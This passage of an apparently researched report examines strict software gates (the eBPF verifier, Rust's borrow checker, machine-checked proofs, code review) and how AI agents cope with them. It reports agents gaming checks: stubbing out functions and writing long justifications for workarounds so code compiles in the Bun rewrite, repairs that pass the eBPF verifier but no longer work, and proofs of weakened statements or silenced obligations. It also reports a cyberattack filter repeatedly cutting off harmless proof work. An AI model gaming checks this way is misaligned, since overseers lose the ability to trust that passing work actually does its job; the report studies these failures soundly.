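An outside review found serious problems as recently as 2026. Mulligan's *Strengthening eBPF Security* reports that the security firm STAR Labs examined the verifier and the compilers that translate eBPF programs into machine code. STAR Labs found no independent security flaws in the compilers but reported 14 problems, eight of them high-risk, including ways past the verifier and a fault that can corrupt memory. Only two of the low-risk problems had been fixed when Mulligan wrote.

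seL4's record is very different, with no known functional defect in its verified code since 2009. The eBPF verifier demands proof from other people's programs, but nobody has proved the whole verifier correct. There has been progress on parts of it. Vishwanathan and Shachnai (2023), in *Verifying the Verifier*, describe a tool that automatically checks the verifier's handling of number ranges each time a developer changes the code.

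The effort to reduce friction explains only some of these faults. The verifier also grew because kernel developers kept adding features for programs to use, and each feature needed new rules. The two causes are related, since people wanted the features for the same ambitious programs that needed the larger budget. Sun and Su's small proof checker is attractive because it would let the verifier accept more programs without making its own reasoning much more complicated.

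### What programmers learn from a rejection

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, studied what programmers see when the verifier rejects their code. They collected 936 reports from programming forums, public code projects and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 of the rejections. Programmers had resolved 191 of these by repairing the source code. In the other 44, or 19%, the source code was correct, and the solution was to change the compiler's settings or behaviour in 18 cases, the environment in 14 and the verifier in 12.

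The true share of false rejections could be higher. The researchers classified each case by where the fix was made, so they would count a correct program as faulty if its author had rewritten it to satisfy the verifier. The kernel's tests also include programs that developers wrote to be rejected, which lowers the measured share.

The verifier's error messages gave little help. In 47% of cases it returned only a general error code for "invalid argument". The most common message, about an invalid memory access, appeared in 28 cases with nine different causes. The verifier reports the instruction at which it stopped, but the mistake is often much earlier, where a fact needed for verification was lost.

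Zheng and colleagues built bpfix, a tool that reads the verifier's detailed log and finds the earlier point where the problem began. In one case, a program correctly checked that a pointer stayed inside a network packet, but the compiler then merged two branches in a way that made the verifier treat the pointer as an ordinary number. The old message identified only the final read, while bpfix shows where the verifier stopped recognizing the pointer and suggests how to make it do so again.

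The kernel's developers reached a similar solution by redesigning the verifier's error messages. Linus Torvalds merged the changes for Linux 7.3 in August 2026, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c*. One old message read, in full, "R7 invalid mem access 'scalar'". The new report shows the line that created the pointer, the later function call that may have moved the packet's data, and the line that then used the outdated pointer, and it ends with a suggested repair. Kumar Kartikeya Dwivedi, who wrote the changes, gave AI tools as one reason, because unclear errors slow down an agent that could otherwise try again within seconds.

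None of this changes which programs pass, so it makes the verifier easier to use without loosening it. But Dwivedi postponed the new reports for programs that exceed the verifier's limits, including the budget that Starovoitov says programmers often exhaust.

### AI agents at the gate

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether clearer messages help language models. They gave three models 75 rejected programs to repair, with either the original log or bpfix's explanation. A repair counted only if the program passed the verifier and did what it was supposed to do. The results for a single attempt were as follows.

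| Model | Message | Passed the verifier | Also worked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | original log | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | bpfix | 22 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | original log | 53 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | bpfix | 64 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2 | original log | 64 | 28 |
| GLM 5.2 | bpfix | 69 | 38 |

The better message helped every model. A second attempt also helped, and it helped GLM 5.2 more than the better message did. GLM 5.2 repaired 38 programs with bpfix and a single attempt, 47 with the original log and one retry, and 52 with both bpfix and a retry. An agent that can easily retry may therefore gain less from clear messages than a person does, and models stronger than these three may gain even less.

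The last two columns matter more for the gate. With the original log, 64 of GLM 5.2's repairs passed the verifier, but 36 of those programs no longer worked as intended. Even with bpfix, 31 of the 69 repairs that passed did not work as intended. The verifier was right to accept them because it checks only that a program cannot harm the kernel, and a packet filter that lets everything through meets that standard.

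There is little evidence yet on how much eBPF code agents write in practice, but the people who maintain eBPF expect a lot of it. According to *BPF in the agentic era* (Alden, 2026), Starovoitov's talk on the subject at a developers' summit in May 2026 was "less of a presentation, more of a scream of realization". *shirudo* (Borkmann and Fastabend, 2026) proposes using eBPF to apply urgent security fixes to running machines and calls an AI agent the "natural author" of such fixes. The verifier could handle thousands of them without human review. But if agents repair rejected fixes as GLM 5.2 did, many would load and still leave the security hole open, so operators would need a second gate that tests whether each fix works.

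## The Rust compiler and Android: a strict checker adopted at scale

Rust is a programming language for the same low-level work as C and C++, and its compiler rejects a lot of code whose equivalent a C++ compiler would accept. A team that finds this too much trouble can usually stay with C++, whereas anyone who wants to run an eBPF program has to satisfy the verifier. Rust has still spread into operating systems, cloud services and browsers, so it is the main case for the view that a strict gate can become usable enough for people to choose it.

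### One rule about references

A C or C++ program can keep using memory after releasing it, or write past the end of a buffer, and attackers exploit both errors. Rust checks buffer limits while the program runs and relies on a part of the compiler called the borrow checker to catch most other memory errors.

The borrow checker's main rule concerns references, which let one part of a program use a value stored elsewhere. A value may have any number of references that only read it, or a single reference that can change it, but never both at once. This short program shows why the rule exists and how the old compiler applied it too broadly:

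```rust
let mut scores = vec![70, 85];
let first = &scores[0];
println!("{}", first);
scores.push(90);
```

The program makes a list, takes a reference to the first item, prints that item and then adds another. Adding an item can force the whole list to move to a larger stretch of memory, and `first` would then point to released memory. That does no harm here, because nothing uses `first` after the third line. The old borrow checker rejected the program anyway, because it assumed that a reference stayed in use until the end of the surrounding block. Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.31 and Rust 2018* (2018) announced a checker that accepts the program, because it follows the paths a program can take and treats a reference as finished after its last use. Rust's developers call this non-lexical lifetimes.

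If the last two lines change places, both checkers correctly reject the program, because it might then print from memory it has already released.

The change lost no safety because the rule stayed the same and only the estimate of when a reference is in use became more exact. Matsakis (2019) explains in *Completing the transition to the new borrow checker* that the new checker also rejected some unsafe programs that bugs in the old one had let through. According to Rust's compiler documentation, those bugs were "basically impossible to fix" in the old design.

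Those extra rejections could have annoyed users as much as Coverity's upgrades did. Rust's developers avoided this by running both checkers for a time. If only the new one rejected the code, the compiler printed a warning and compiled it anyway. The warnings became errors in version 1.40, planned for December 2019. By then the developers had identified which published packages would stop compiling and made sure the widely used ones had corrected versions. The warning period did not loosen the gate, because the same code had previously compiled without a warning.

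The Rust compiler still rejects some correct programs. A common example looks up an entry in a table, returns a reference to it if it exists, and otherwise adds a new entry. The compiler treats the reference as still in use even when the lookup found nothing, so it rejects the program. Rust's developers had a checker that could handle this in 2018, but it was far too slow on some programs. Huey (2026), in *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly*, announced a redesigned version for testing in August 2026, and the developers aimed to make it standard by the end of the year. It adds little to compile times for most of the 10,000 most popular packages, but the worst case they found took two to three times as long to compile. Huey says there are no firm plans to accept more programs after that, because this version fixes the most common false rejections.

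### Clearer errors, slow builds

The 2018 checker also gave better error messages. When the old compiler rejected a program like the swapped version above, it marked the closing bracket where the reference went out of scope. The new message marks the later line that uses the reference, which is where the programmer needs to look. Some other messages were worse at first. The old checker stayed in the compiler until 2022 partly to supply its messages, and Rust Blog (2022) credits two contributors with checking each case that had got worse.

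Rust's compiler messages often suggest a fix, and the `--explain` option gives a longer account of an error. The developers doubted that anyone found this useful, but many respondents to the 2025 user survey did, according to Rust Blog's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026). A tool could automatically update old code for the 2018 edition of Rust.

The surveys suggest that Rust is becoming easier for its users. The share who said they could work productively in Rust rose from 47% in 2023 to 53.5% in 2024, according to heise's *Rust programming language*, and to 56.8% in 2025, according to daily.dev's *Rust developers have three big worries*. Part of that rise could come from the same people gaining experience. The surveys also mostly miss people who gave up or never started. Among the non-users who did answer, ITdaily's *Developers embrace Rust* reports that about 31% named the difficulty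 of learning Rust as their main reason for not using it.

Compile times have been a more stubborn complaint. *Rust compiler performance survey 2025 results* (Beránek, 2025) describes a separate survey with more than 3,700 responses, in which people rated build speed 6 out of 10 on average. For the project that troubled them most, 55% waited more than ten seconds to rebuild after a change. Around 45% of those who had stopped using Rust gave long compile times as a reason. Beránek blames the final step that joins compiled pieces into one program, and the recompiling of every package that depends on a changed one. The borrow checker isn't the main cause, but users who leave Rust over slow builds still stop using its strict checks.

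### What happened at Google

Android provides the best evidence on whether a strict checker is worth the trouble. Google started writing parts of its phone operating system in Rust while continuing to write others in C++. In the first three quarters of 2025, its own developers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's security vulnerabilities for the first time that year, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the falling share was not simply due to other kinds of vulnerability becoming more common.

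Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its faults. But even if Google had found only one in ten of the memory vulnerabilities in the Rust code, the rate would be 2 per million lines, about 500 times lower than the C and C++ rate.

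The figures on everyday work were less expected. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. After merging, Google had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes.

To make the comparison fair, Vander Stoep included only changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, and compared changes within the same size class. Rust fits slightly more functionality into each line, so matching by size favours C++ a little. The trend also held as more people adopted Rust, which makes it less likely that the results came from a few enthusiasts.

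The comparison does not control for the task. If developers choose Rust for new components and C++ for changes to old, tangled ones, the changes to old components would cause more trouble in any language. Vander Stoep also does not compare the same person's work in both languages. Some of the fourfold difference in rollbacks probably comes from the kind of work, and some from features of Rust other than the borrow checker, such as automatic memory clean-up. The data make it unlikely that Rust slows Android's developers down much overall, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from the strict check.

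### How a stricter check can save work

If a compiler error saves a reviewer from finding the same mistake, or saves the team from withdrawing the change a week later, the strict check can pay for itself. Let d be the extra time a programmer spends satisfying the compiler on each change. Let s be the review time, k the share of changes that the team later rolls back, and R the cost of each rollback, with subscripts for the two languages. The stricter language saves work when

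$$d < (s_{C} - s_{R}) + (k_{C} - k_{R})R.$$

Suppose a C++ change takes an hour to review, the team rolls back 4% of such changes, and each rollback takes 20 hours of work. If Rust cuts review time by a quarter and the rollback rate to 1%, it saves 15 minutes of review and an expected 36 minutes of rollback work per change. A programmer could then spend up to 51 extra minutes on compiler errors before Rust became slower. If half of the C++ rollbacks would have happened in Rust too, the limit would be 39 minutes.

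Android's experience with Rust supports de Moura's claim that passing a strict gate can take less effort than avoiding it, even when no regulator demands proof. Developers who fix compiler errors get some of the benefit themselves, through faster reviews and fewer withdrawn changes, so they have less reason to bypass the gate. Early feedback also helps, as it did at Facebook, and a compiler error arrives even earlier than a review comment.

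AI agents make the trade-off more favorable because they can do most of the extra work of satisfying the compiler, while people save time in review. As the volume of code grows, people's time is scarcer than agents' time.

### How well agents answer the compiler

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven language models recover from compiler errors on two tasks that provoke many of them: translating C libraries into Rust and writing small tools that use recently changed libraries. Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of the models' outputs failed to compile. When the models could read the compiler's messages and try again, for up to 15 or 20 rounds, the failure rate fell by more than two-thirds, to 20.7%.

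They also tested a tool that gives feedback earlier. It fills the gaps in a half-written program with placeholders that cannot themselves cause errors, then passes the result to the ordinary compiler. In the median case, the compiler reports a mistake three lines after the model makes it, compared with 89 lines if it checks only the finished file. With the tool, only 13.1% of outputs failed to compile. The results for four of the models on the translation task show how much the benefit varies.

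| Model | Failed to compile, no feedback | Feedback after writing | Feedback during writing | Passed tests, feedback after writing | Passed tests, feedback during writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 46.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.8% | 38.6% | 11.0% | 39.9% | 53.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 85.5% | 36.0% | 35.1% | 30.3% | 33.3% |

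The two strongest models could already repair nearly everything the compiler rejected, so earlier feedback helped them little. But more than a third of their translations still failed the tests. GLM 5.2 had the same problem with eBPF programs.

Agents may struggle more with names and types than with borrowing. In *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents*, Xiang, He and colleagues (2026) gave real problems from 34 Rust projects to agents based on models from early 2025. The 13 most common errors made up 84% of the total, and none was about borrowing. Most came from wrong names, missing imports and mismatched types. The compiler looks for borrowing errors only after names and types are in order, which lowers their reported share, but many of the common mistakes would also have stopped a C++ program from compiling.

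### A million lines in eleven days

The largest test so far is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. It was about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and its developers kept fixing memory errors one at a time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how AI agents translated all of it into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents used. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

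The first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors. A script saved them to a file and divided them among 64 agents working in groups of four. In each group, one agent fixed the errors, two looked for faults in the fix and one applied the corrections. The agents could not run the compiler whenever they liked, because simultaneous builds would have slowed everything down. Slow compilation, a nuisance to one programmer, limits how often dozens of agents can get feedback from the gate.

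Sumner had considered a style guide for memory management in the old language and concluded that "compiler errors are a better feedback loop than a style guide." A compiler catches every violation of the rules it enforces and reports the location to the agent, while a style guide relies on reviewers to notice violations.

When told to get the code to compile, the agents also took shortcuts. They replaced troublesome functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds, and the compiler accepted the code. Sumner instructed the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Bun's tests, with over a million checks, would have exposed many of the empty functions later. Even so, 19 known regressions got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests. One came from an assertion that did necessary work as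 a side effect. Zig always ran that work, but Rust drops such assertions from finished builds.

### Counting the exceptions

Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks. Inside a block marked `unsafe`, they may use raw pointers, which the borrow checker does not track, and call functions written in C. Most other checks still apply. Operating systems need such code to control hardware, and about 4% of Android's Rust is in `unsafe` blocks. The near-miss on Android came from one of these blocks. Because the blocks are labelled, reviewers can find them and give them extra attention, and anyone can count them.

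A rising share of `unsafe` code would suggest that agents were loosening the gate to get their work through. There is no good measurement of this share over time, and the available figures come mostly from translation experiments. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports `unsafe` blocks in about 1.2% of its validated programs. A plain language model did about as well, while a rival method put 98% of its code in such blocks. In *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026), the share of unsafe lines stayed below 3% on two benchmarks and reached 3.39% in one case on a harder one. Test programs like these rarely deal with hardware or large C libraries, so agents have little reason to use `unsafe`.

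Bun is a harder case. About 4% of its code is in `unsafe` blocks, a share similar to Android's. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI produced, counted 13,365 blocks and judged that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 had to stay. Many of the avoidable blocks exist because the agents copied the structure of the old program, as Sumner had asked. The available figures don't show agents abusing the exception, but nobody has compared human and AI code doing the same work in the same project, before and after agents arrived.

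### No specification to write

Rust had an advantage over many gates because its designers chose one family of properties, mostly about memory and types, that the compiler checks in every program. Programmers write type annotations and sometimes state how long a reference must last, but they don't have to specify what the program should do. So, as with the eBPF verifier, more code needs more computing but no more specification review. But without that specification, the compiler cannot check whether a program does what it should, such as whether a sorting routine sorts its input.

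Google also applied the gate mainly to new code. Its developers could keep shipping without first bringing decades of C++ up to Rust's standard, and the number of memory vulnerabilities still fell. An organisation that imposed a strict check on all its existing code would face a workload more like Bun's.

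## Proofs written and repaired by AI agents

Proofs can cover the behaviour that Rust's compiler leaves unchecked, but for real systems they used to take years of expert work. The first seL4 proof took between 11 and 20 person-years. In 2026 several research projects left nearly all the proof writing to AI agents and recorded the cost.

### Writing a proof from scratch

In the most ambitious of these projects, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), at MIT, verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching, with agents running Anthropic's Claude Code. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes how they verified its 6,657 lines of C and assembly in 102 days, including the time they spent building the framework for the proof. Even if both had worked every day, the total would be 204 person-days for a kernel not much smaller than seL4.

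Later seL4 proofs show that one program cannot read another's data without permission. The xv6 proof does not show this, or that the system keeps making progress. In other respects xv6 was harder to verify. It runs on eight processor cores at once and allows interrupts while the kernel is running, whereas seL4's multi-core proof is not due until 2028. The xv6 proof also covers the finished binary file, running on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer, so an error by the compiler would make the proof fail.

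The main theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Much of the system has to be correct for this to be true. It would be false if, for example, the kernel mixed up two programs' memory or lost the file containing the echo program in a power cut.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in its text-search program. In one bug, the kernel started a new program without clearing the processor's instruction cache, so the processor could run instructions left over from an earlier program. People normally run xv6 on an emulator that does not reproduce this behaviour, so testing there would not have revealed the bug.

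The finished development has almost 1.6 million lines, of which scripts generated about 331,000 and agents wrote the rest. That is about 240 lines for each line of the kernel, ten times the ratio of seL4's first proof. Some of the length was deliberate, because spelling out an argument takes more lines but less time to check. The agents often did this, while human proof engineers like short commands that make the proof assistant search for the argument.

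Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, about 60 a day, and half of them had 13 words or fewer. The long ones were mostly design decisions. Their Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers, but flat-rate subscriptions may understate the cost of the computing. The agents read about 174 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens, the reading alone would cost $87,000, still much less than an engineer's salary for ten years.

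A second project verified smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. Nobody can correct a contract's code once it is deployed, and the main compiler for the Ethereum blockchain has a history of bugs. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) therefore had agents prove that the compiled code of 35 contracts behaves according to a readable specification. They measured the work in detail for nine of the most difficult contracts. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each of these proofs took 6 to 35 hours of agent time, and four of the nine needed no human input after the initial prompt. The two subscriptions they used cost $400 for the month.

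Another strict gate, OpenAI's filter against cyberattacks, caused some of the delay by repeatedly flagging this harmless work. It cut eight consecutive turns short while an agent was specifying one contract, and it split another contract's proof into three sessions.

Philipp's security software is larger than either project, at 77,700 lines, of which a person wrote 1,800. Its estimated saving in supervision comes from a single comparison. He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured more broadly in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. Their system combines small language models, trained on individual steps from existing proofs, with tools that repair faulty steps and discard hopeless ones. It proved up to 77.6% of a set of theorems from seL4 and reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 79.8% on average when they worked with it.

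The theorems in that study already existed, so nobody had to write a specification. Suppose proof writing takes 80% of a project's effort and specification takes the other 20%. Cutting proof writing by 79.8% would leave about 36% of the original effort, and more than half of that would be specification.

### Repairing a proof after a change

A proof about a binary file breaks easily. If a programmer adds one line of C, the compiler may move most of the kernel to new addresses, and any proof that refers to an address has to change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would be willing to repair the proofs after each compilation.

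They nevertheless moved the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times and could time 25 of these updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the quickest took two minutes. The 25 updates took 39.5 hours in all, or 1.8% of the agents' total time. They had also asked the agents to make future updates easier, for instance by having proofs refer to a function by name instead of by address.

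The slowest update took 12.2 hours, nearly a third of that total, and required a specification change because the C code had gained a check. When only addresses move, the old reasoning still holds and an agent just has to update the addresses, but when a function's specification changes, every proof that relied on the old one may need new reasoning, and those proofs can be spread over many files. The update also shifted most of the kernel's addresses, so the new check may not account for all of the extra time. But changing existing specifications was the slowest work throughout the project. While strengthening the specifications for the "echo" theorem, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found problems one at a time, and each attempt took about an hour.

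Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou ran a more controlled test on Safe, a contract used as a digital wallet. They reverted its source code to an earlier version, reapplied the later changes one by one, and had an agent repair the proof each time. They also changed the compiler's settings without changing the source. The original proof had taken 18 hours and 14 minutes.

| Change to Safe | Specification lines added / removed | Prompts | Agent time |
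|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | 5 / 38 | 1 | 1 h 41 min |
| First replayed change | 4 / 3 | 1 | 44 min |
| Second replayed change | 22 / 0 | 1 | 39 min |
| Third replayed change | 4 / 2 | 1 | 1 h 23 min |
| New optimisation setting | 0 / 0 | 1 | 28 min |
| Different compiler pipeline | 6 / 3 | 14 | 11 h 3 min |

Changing the specification doesn't always make a proof slow to repair. The change that added 22 lines to the specification was the quickest of the source changes to repair. The switch to a different compiler pipeline left the source alone but rearranged the compiled code so much that the agent had to write a largely new proof. The amount of repair work seems to depend on how much of the old argument still holds, which a manager would find hard to judge from the size of a change.

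Some changes to a program require no repair to its proof. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often an old proof still works after a refactoring, which changes how a program is written but not how it behaves. They generated 458 altered versions of 185 small Lean programs, using changes such as swapping *a + b* for *b + a*, reversing a condition, or moving code into a separate helper function. Lean proved that each altered version always gives the same result as the original, and Mandiga and Li then reran the old proofs unchanged.

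Moving code into a helper broke the most proofs. On average, only 4.3% of the proofs supplied with the benchmark still passed, compared with 13.3% to 26.8% of the proofs from three specialised AI models. Every failure was a false rejection, because the program was still correct.

Many of these proofs used a Lean instruction that replaces the function's name with its definition and then simplifies. After the refactoring, the definition was only a call to the helper, so the simplification made no progress. Adding the helper's name to the instruction often fixed the proof. Mandiga and Li tried simple edits of this kind on 139 failures and repaired 109 of them.

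The programs in this study were very short, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters and could prove no more than about one task in six. The supplied proofs were meant to confirm that the benchmark was sound, not to survive later changes. The results therefore show how easily a proof can break, but give little idea of how much work it takes to maintain a large one. When one model wrote several valid proofs for the same program, those proofs often survived different changes, so as a precaution a team could ask an agent for several proofs and keep the one that survives the most changes.

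### What a reader still has to trust

Somebody has to read the statement that the 1.6 million lines about xv6 prove, though nobody needs to read the lines themselves. The theorem about the console depends on 4,627 lines of definitions. About 1,600 of these describe what the console may show, and nearly all the rest describe the memory, the devices and what happens when the power fails. The theorem also depends on about 21,200 lines of the official RISC-V model, which specifies how the processor behaves.

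Someone who accepts the official model has to read 0.3% of the whole development. That text is about 70% as long as the kernel, so reading it instead of the kernel saves only about 30%. But reading the kernel's code would not establish what it does in every case. The hardware definitions would also serve for other software on the same machine, so a second verified system could need much less new reading.

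The agents also wrote specifications for the kernel's individual functions, about 85,000 lines including the definitions they use. People do not have to trust these specifications, because if one is too weak for the proof of another function that relies on it, the proof assistant rejects the final theorem. A theorem about the whole system therefore lets engineers skip most of even the parts that Hickey wanted them to read.

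A proof cannot show that the hardware descriptions match a real machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared theirs with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, using 77 small test programs, and found 35 differences. Many were harmless, but the disk they described always carried out requests in order, while the emulated one sometimes did not, and their original description of memory ruled out some results that the emulator produced. They corrected both descriptions and had to revise the proofs that depended on them.

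The smart-contract proofs have a larger trusted base for a different reason. They involve calculations on long byte strings, which Lean's proof-checking kernel stores inefficiently, and on real contracts the kernel runs out of working space. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou therefore used a shortcut called `native_decide`, which compiles the calculation, runs it at full speed outside the kernel, and adds a successful result to the proof as an assumption.

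The shortcut was necessary as well as fast, but it makes the proofs depend on Lean's compiler and the program that runs the compiled code. An error in either could cause Lean to accept a false statement. De Moura's argument for Lean was that a kernel of a few thousand lines checks everything, but it doesn't check everything in the proofs for these 35 contracts. This makes the gate slightly looser than it would be if the kernel could do the calculations itself.

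Four of the nine measured theorems also have conditions attached. Most of these conditions exclude events that cannot happen, such as a transaction that pays for more computation than any block on the chain can hold. One excludes a more plausible event, a request for an extremely large number of storage slots, which makes Uniswap's pool manager return a malformed answer.

These conditions narrow what the gate establishes, but a person approved them. On one contract, the agent worked for 21 hours before reporting that the theorem was false as stated, and Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou then added the condition. This is much better than a silent exception, but it still requires a supervisor who knows enough to tell a harmless condition from one that hides a fault.

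The specifications for the nine contracts are also long, at 9,131 lines compared with 8,229 lines of original source code. Someone who wants to know whether a contract treats its users fairly therefore has at least as much to read as before. But the proof covers everything between the specification and the code that runs, including compiler errors. In two contracts, checking the specification against the compiled code revealed a known compiler bug that thousands of random tests had missed.

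A reader can avoid some of that length by proving a short statement about the specification and carrying it over to the compiled code. For a simple token, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou proved that the total supply always equals the sum of everyone's balances, which takes one line to state and which any token holder can understand.

### Faults that survived the proof

All of Philipp's proof obligations passed, but the software still had faults. One was in FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The proofs missed this because they showed only that the code would not crash or misuse memory. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

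The estimate that supervision became 20 to 40 times cheaper also comes from the FrodoKEM module. The comparison with a junior developer is reasonable, because the developer's proof would have covered the same limited properties. But the saving applies to a kind of proof that could not have caught this fault.

The swapped fields in the SSH program were even easier to miss. The connection appeared to open normally because the opening steps do not use the keys that the agent had calculated wrongly. Two copies of the program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without errors, so the fault only showed up in a test against OpenSSH, which other people had written from the same standard.

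Tests that an agent writes for its own code have the same weakness, since they can repeat its misreading of the standard. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form that a prover can use. The order of the fields would then be a proof obligation, so the proof would fail if the agent swapped them. Other properties are harder to put into a specification of what a program computes. Encryption code can give the right answer and still leak a key because it runs slightly longer for some keys than for others. To address that risk, Philipp required the agent's code to pass checks by two timing tools.

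In the other projects, people found faults in theorems that the proof assistant had already accepted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents had proved that the file system survives crashes, but the theorem assumed that the machine started with a brand-new disk after every reboot, so it established nothing about files saved before a crash. An agent had noted the problem in a long planning document that nobody had read in full. Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it near the end of the project, when they asked whether all the work in progress was finished, expecting a yes.

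*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar near miss. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that finds memory no longer in use and frees it. To save time, it sorts objects by age and concentrates on the young ones. The old proof relied on older objects never pointing to younger ones, which was true as long as programs could not alter an object after creating it.

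Wang was extending the collector to objects that programs can alter, which made that assumption false. An old object could now point to a young one, and a collector that looked only at the young objects might free memory still in use. The new collector therefore keeps a list of such pointers. OpenAI's Codex proposed a replacement assumption, that every pointer from an old object to a young one is on the list, and Wang judged it correct. The repair took 415 prompts and 59.3 hours of agent time between 22 April and 3 May 2026, on top of groundwork that people had begun in late 2024.

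The proof assistant accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, Wang checked whether the C code's specification met the theorem's assumptions and found that it still contained the old condition. As written, the proof covered the new collector only when no old object pointed to a young one, but the extension was meant to handle cases where one did. Nearly a third of the prompts came after 29 April.

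Besides proving the wrong statement, agents sometimes silenced an obligation instead of meeting it, and human review caught it.

### Where people's attention went

The records of prompts and running time give a rough idea of how much supervision each kind of work needed.

| Work | Prompts | Agent hours | Prompts per 10 agent hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6, whole project | 6,058 | 2,153 | 28 |
| xv6, 25 timed updates | 157 | 39.5 | 40 |
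| CertiGC extension | 415 | 59.3 | 70 |
| Seven smart contracts, specifications | 35 | 16.9 | 21 |
| The same seven contracts, proofs | 17 | 163.2 | 1 |

The projects counted prompts and hours differently, so the last two rows are the most comparable. Writing the specifications took about a tenth as much agent time as the proofs but twice as many prompts. One difficult contract accounts for 16 of the 35 prompts, and several prompts only approved changes to files, but the contrast remains without that contract.

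Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent much of their attention on design. The agents described everything in the file system in terms of raw disk blocks, and their specifications became too long and fragile to use. The work advanced after the researchers made them introduce the concepts of files and directories. The agents were also poor at deciding which part of the kernel should control which shared data. Several times an agent spent days adding theorems without getting closer to its goal. The remedy was to discard the work and start again with a more precise instruction, which took three attempts in three cases.

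Agents may take over some of this work as well. One agent had spent about two days revising a faulty plan when the researchers asked a second agent, and then a third, to review it. After about ten rounds of review over a few hours, the plan was sound, and the original agent finished the proof in another two hours.

Writing proofs now takes far less effort, and so does repairing them when the old reasoning still holds. In the load formula for the invented company, the time people spend on each false rejection is now very small, while the time they spend reviewing each specification has fallen much less.

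Checking also still takes machine time, about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine for the full xv6 proof. If each change needed a 35-minute repair and a full check before the next could start, a team working day and night could merge about 87 changes a week, far fewer than the invented company's 4,000. Agents later translated the whole proof from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean, where checking is about five times as fast, which would raise the limit to about 200. A team with more changes than that would have to check them in batches or divide its software into parts that it can verify separately.

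Ordinary teams also seem unlikely to get the same results. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have published on verified file systems since at least 2017, and Wang helped create the framework CertiGC is built on. They knew what their theorems were supposed to mean, so they could recognise one that was too weak. Once the proof assistant accepted the crash theorem, a team without that background would have had no obvious reason to look further.

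As researchers, they also had time to throw away several days of an agent's work and ask a better question. A team with a release deadline could instead add an assumption or narrow the theorem, and the build would pass. Teams that tried agents on a proof and gave up are also less likely to publish what happened.

The choice of software also helped. The basic Unix interface is decades old, published standards define the cryptography, and deployed contracts do not change, so each specification can serve for a long time. A team whose product changes every week would need something like the 12-hour update much more often.

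## Human code review at two companies whose AI output surged

Most software teams use code review as their main gate, rather than a theorem that could be weakened when a release is due. In code review, a colleague reads a pull request and either approves it or asks for changes. Most of the work is reading, and people don't read faster because an agent wrote the code. Accounts from two companies show what can happen to code review when AI output surges.

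### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company let them use AI tools without a spending limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which does not name the company, studies the results using 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

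Early adopters were already far more productive, so comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 28 while those coworkers went from 20 to 22, they would attribute to AI a rise of about 27%, not 40%.

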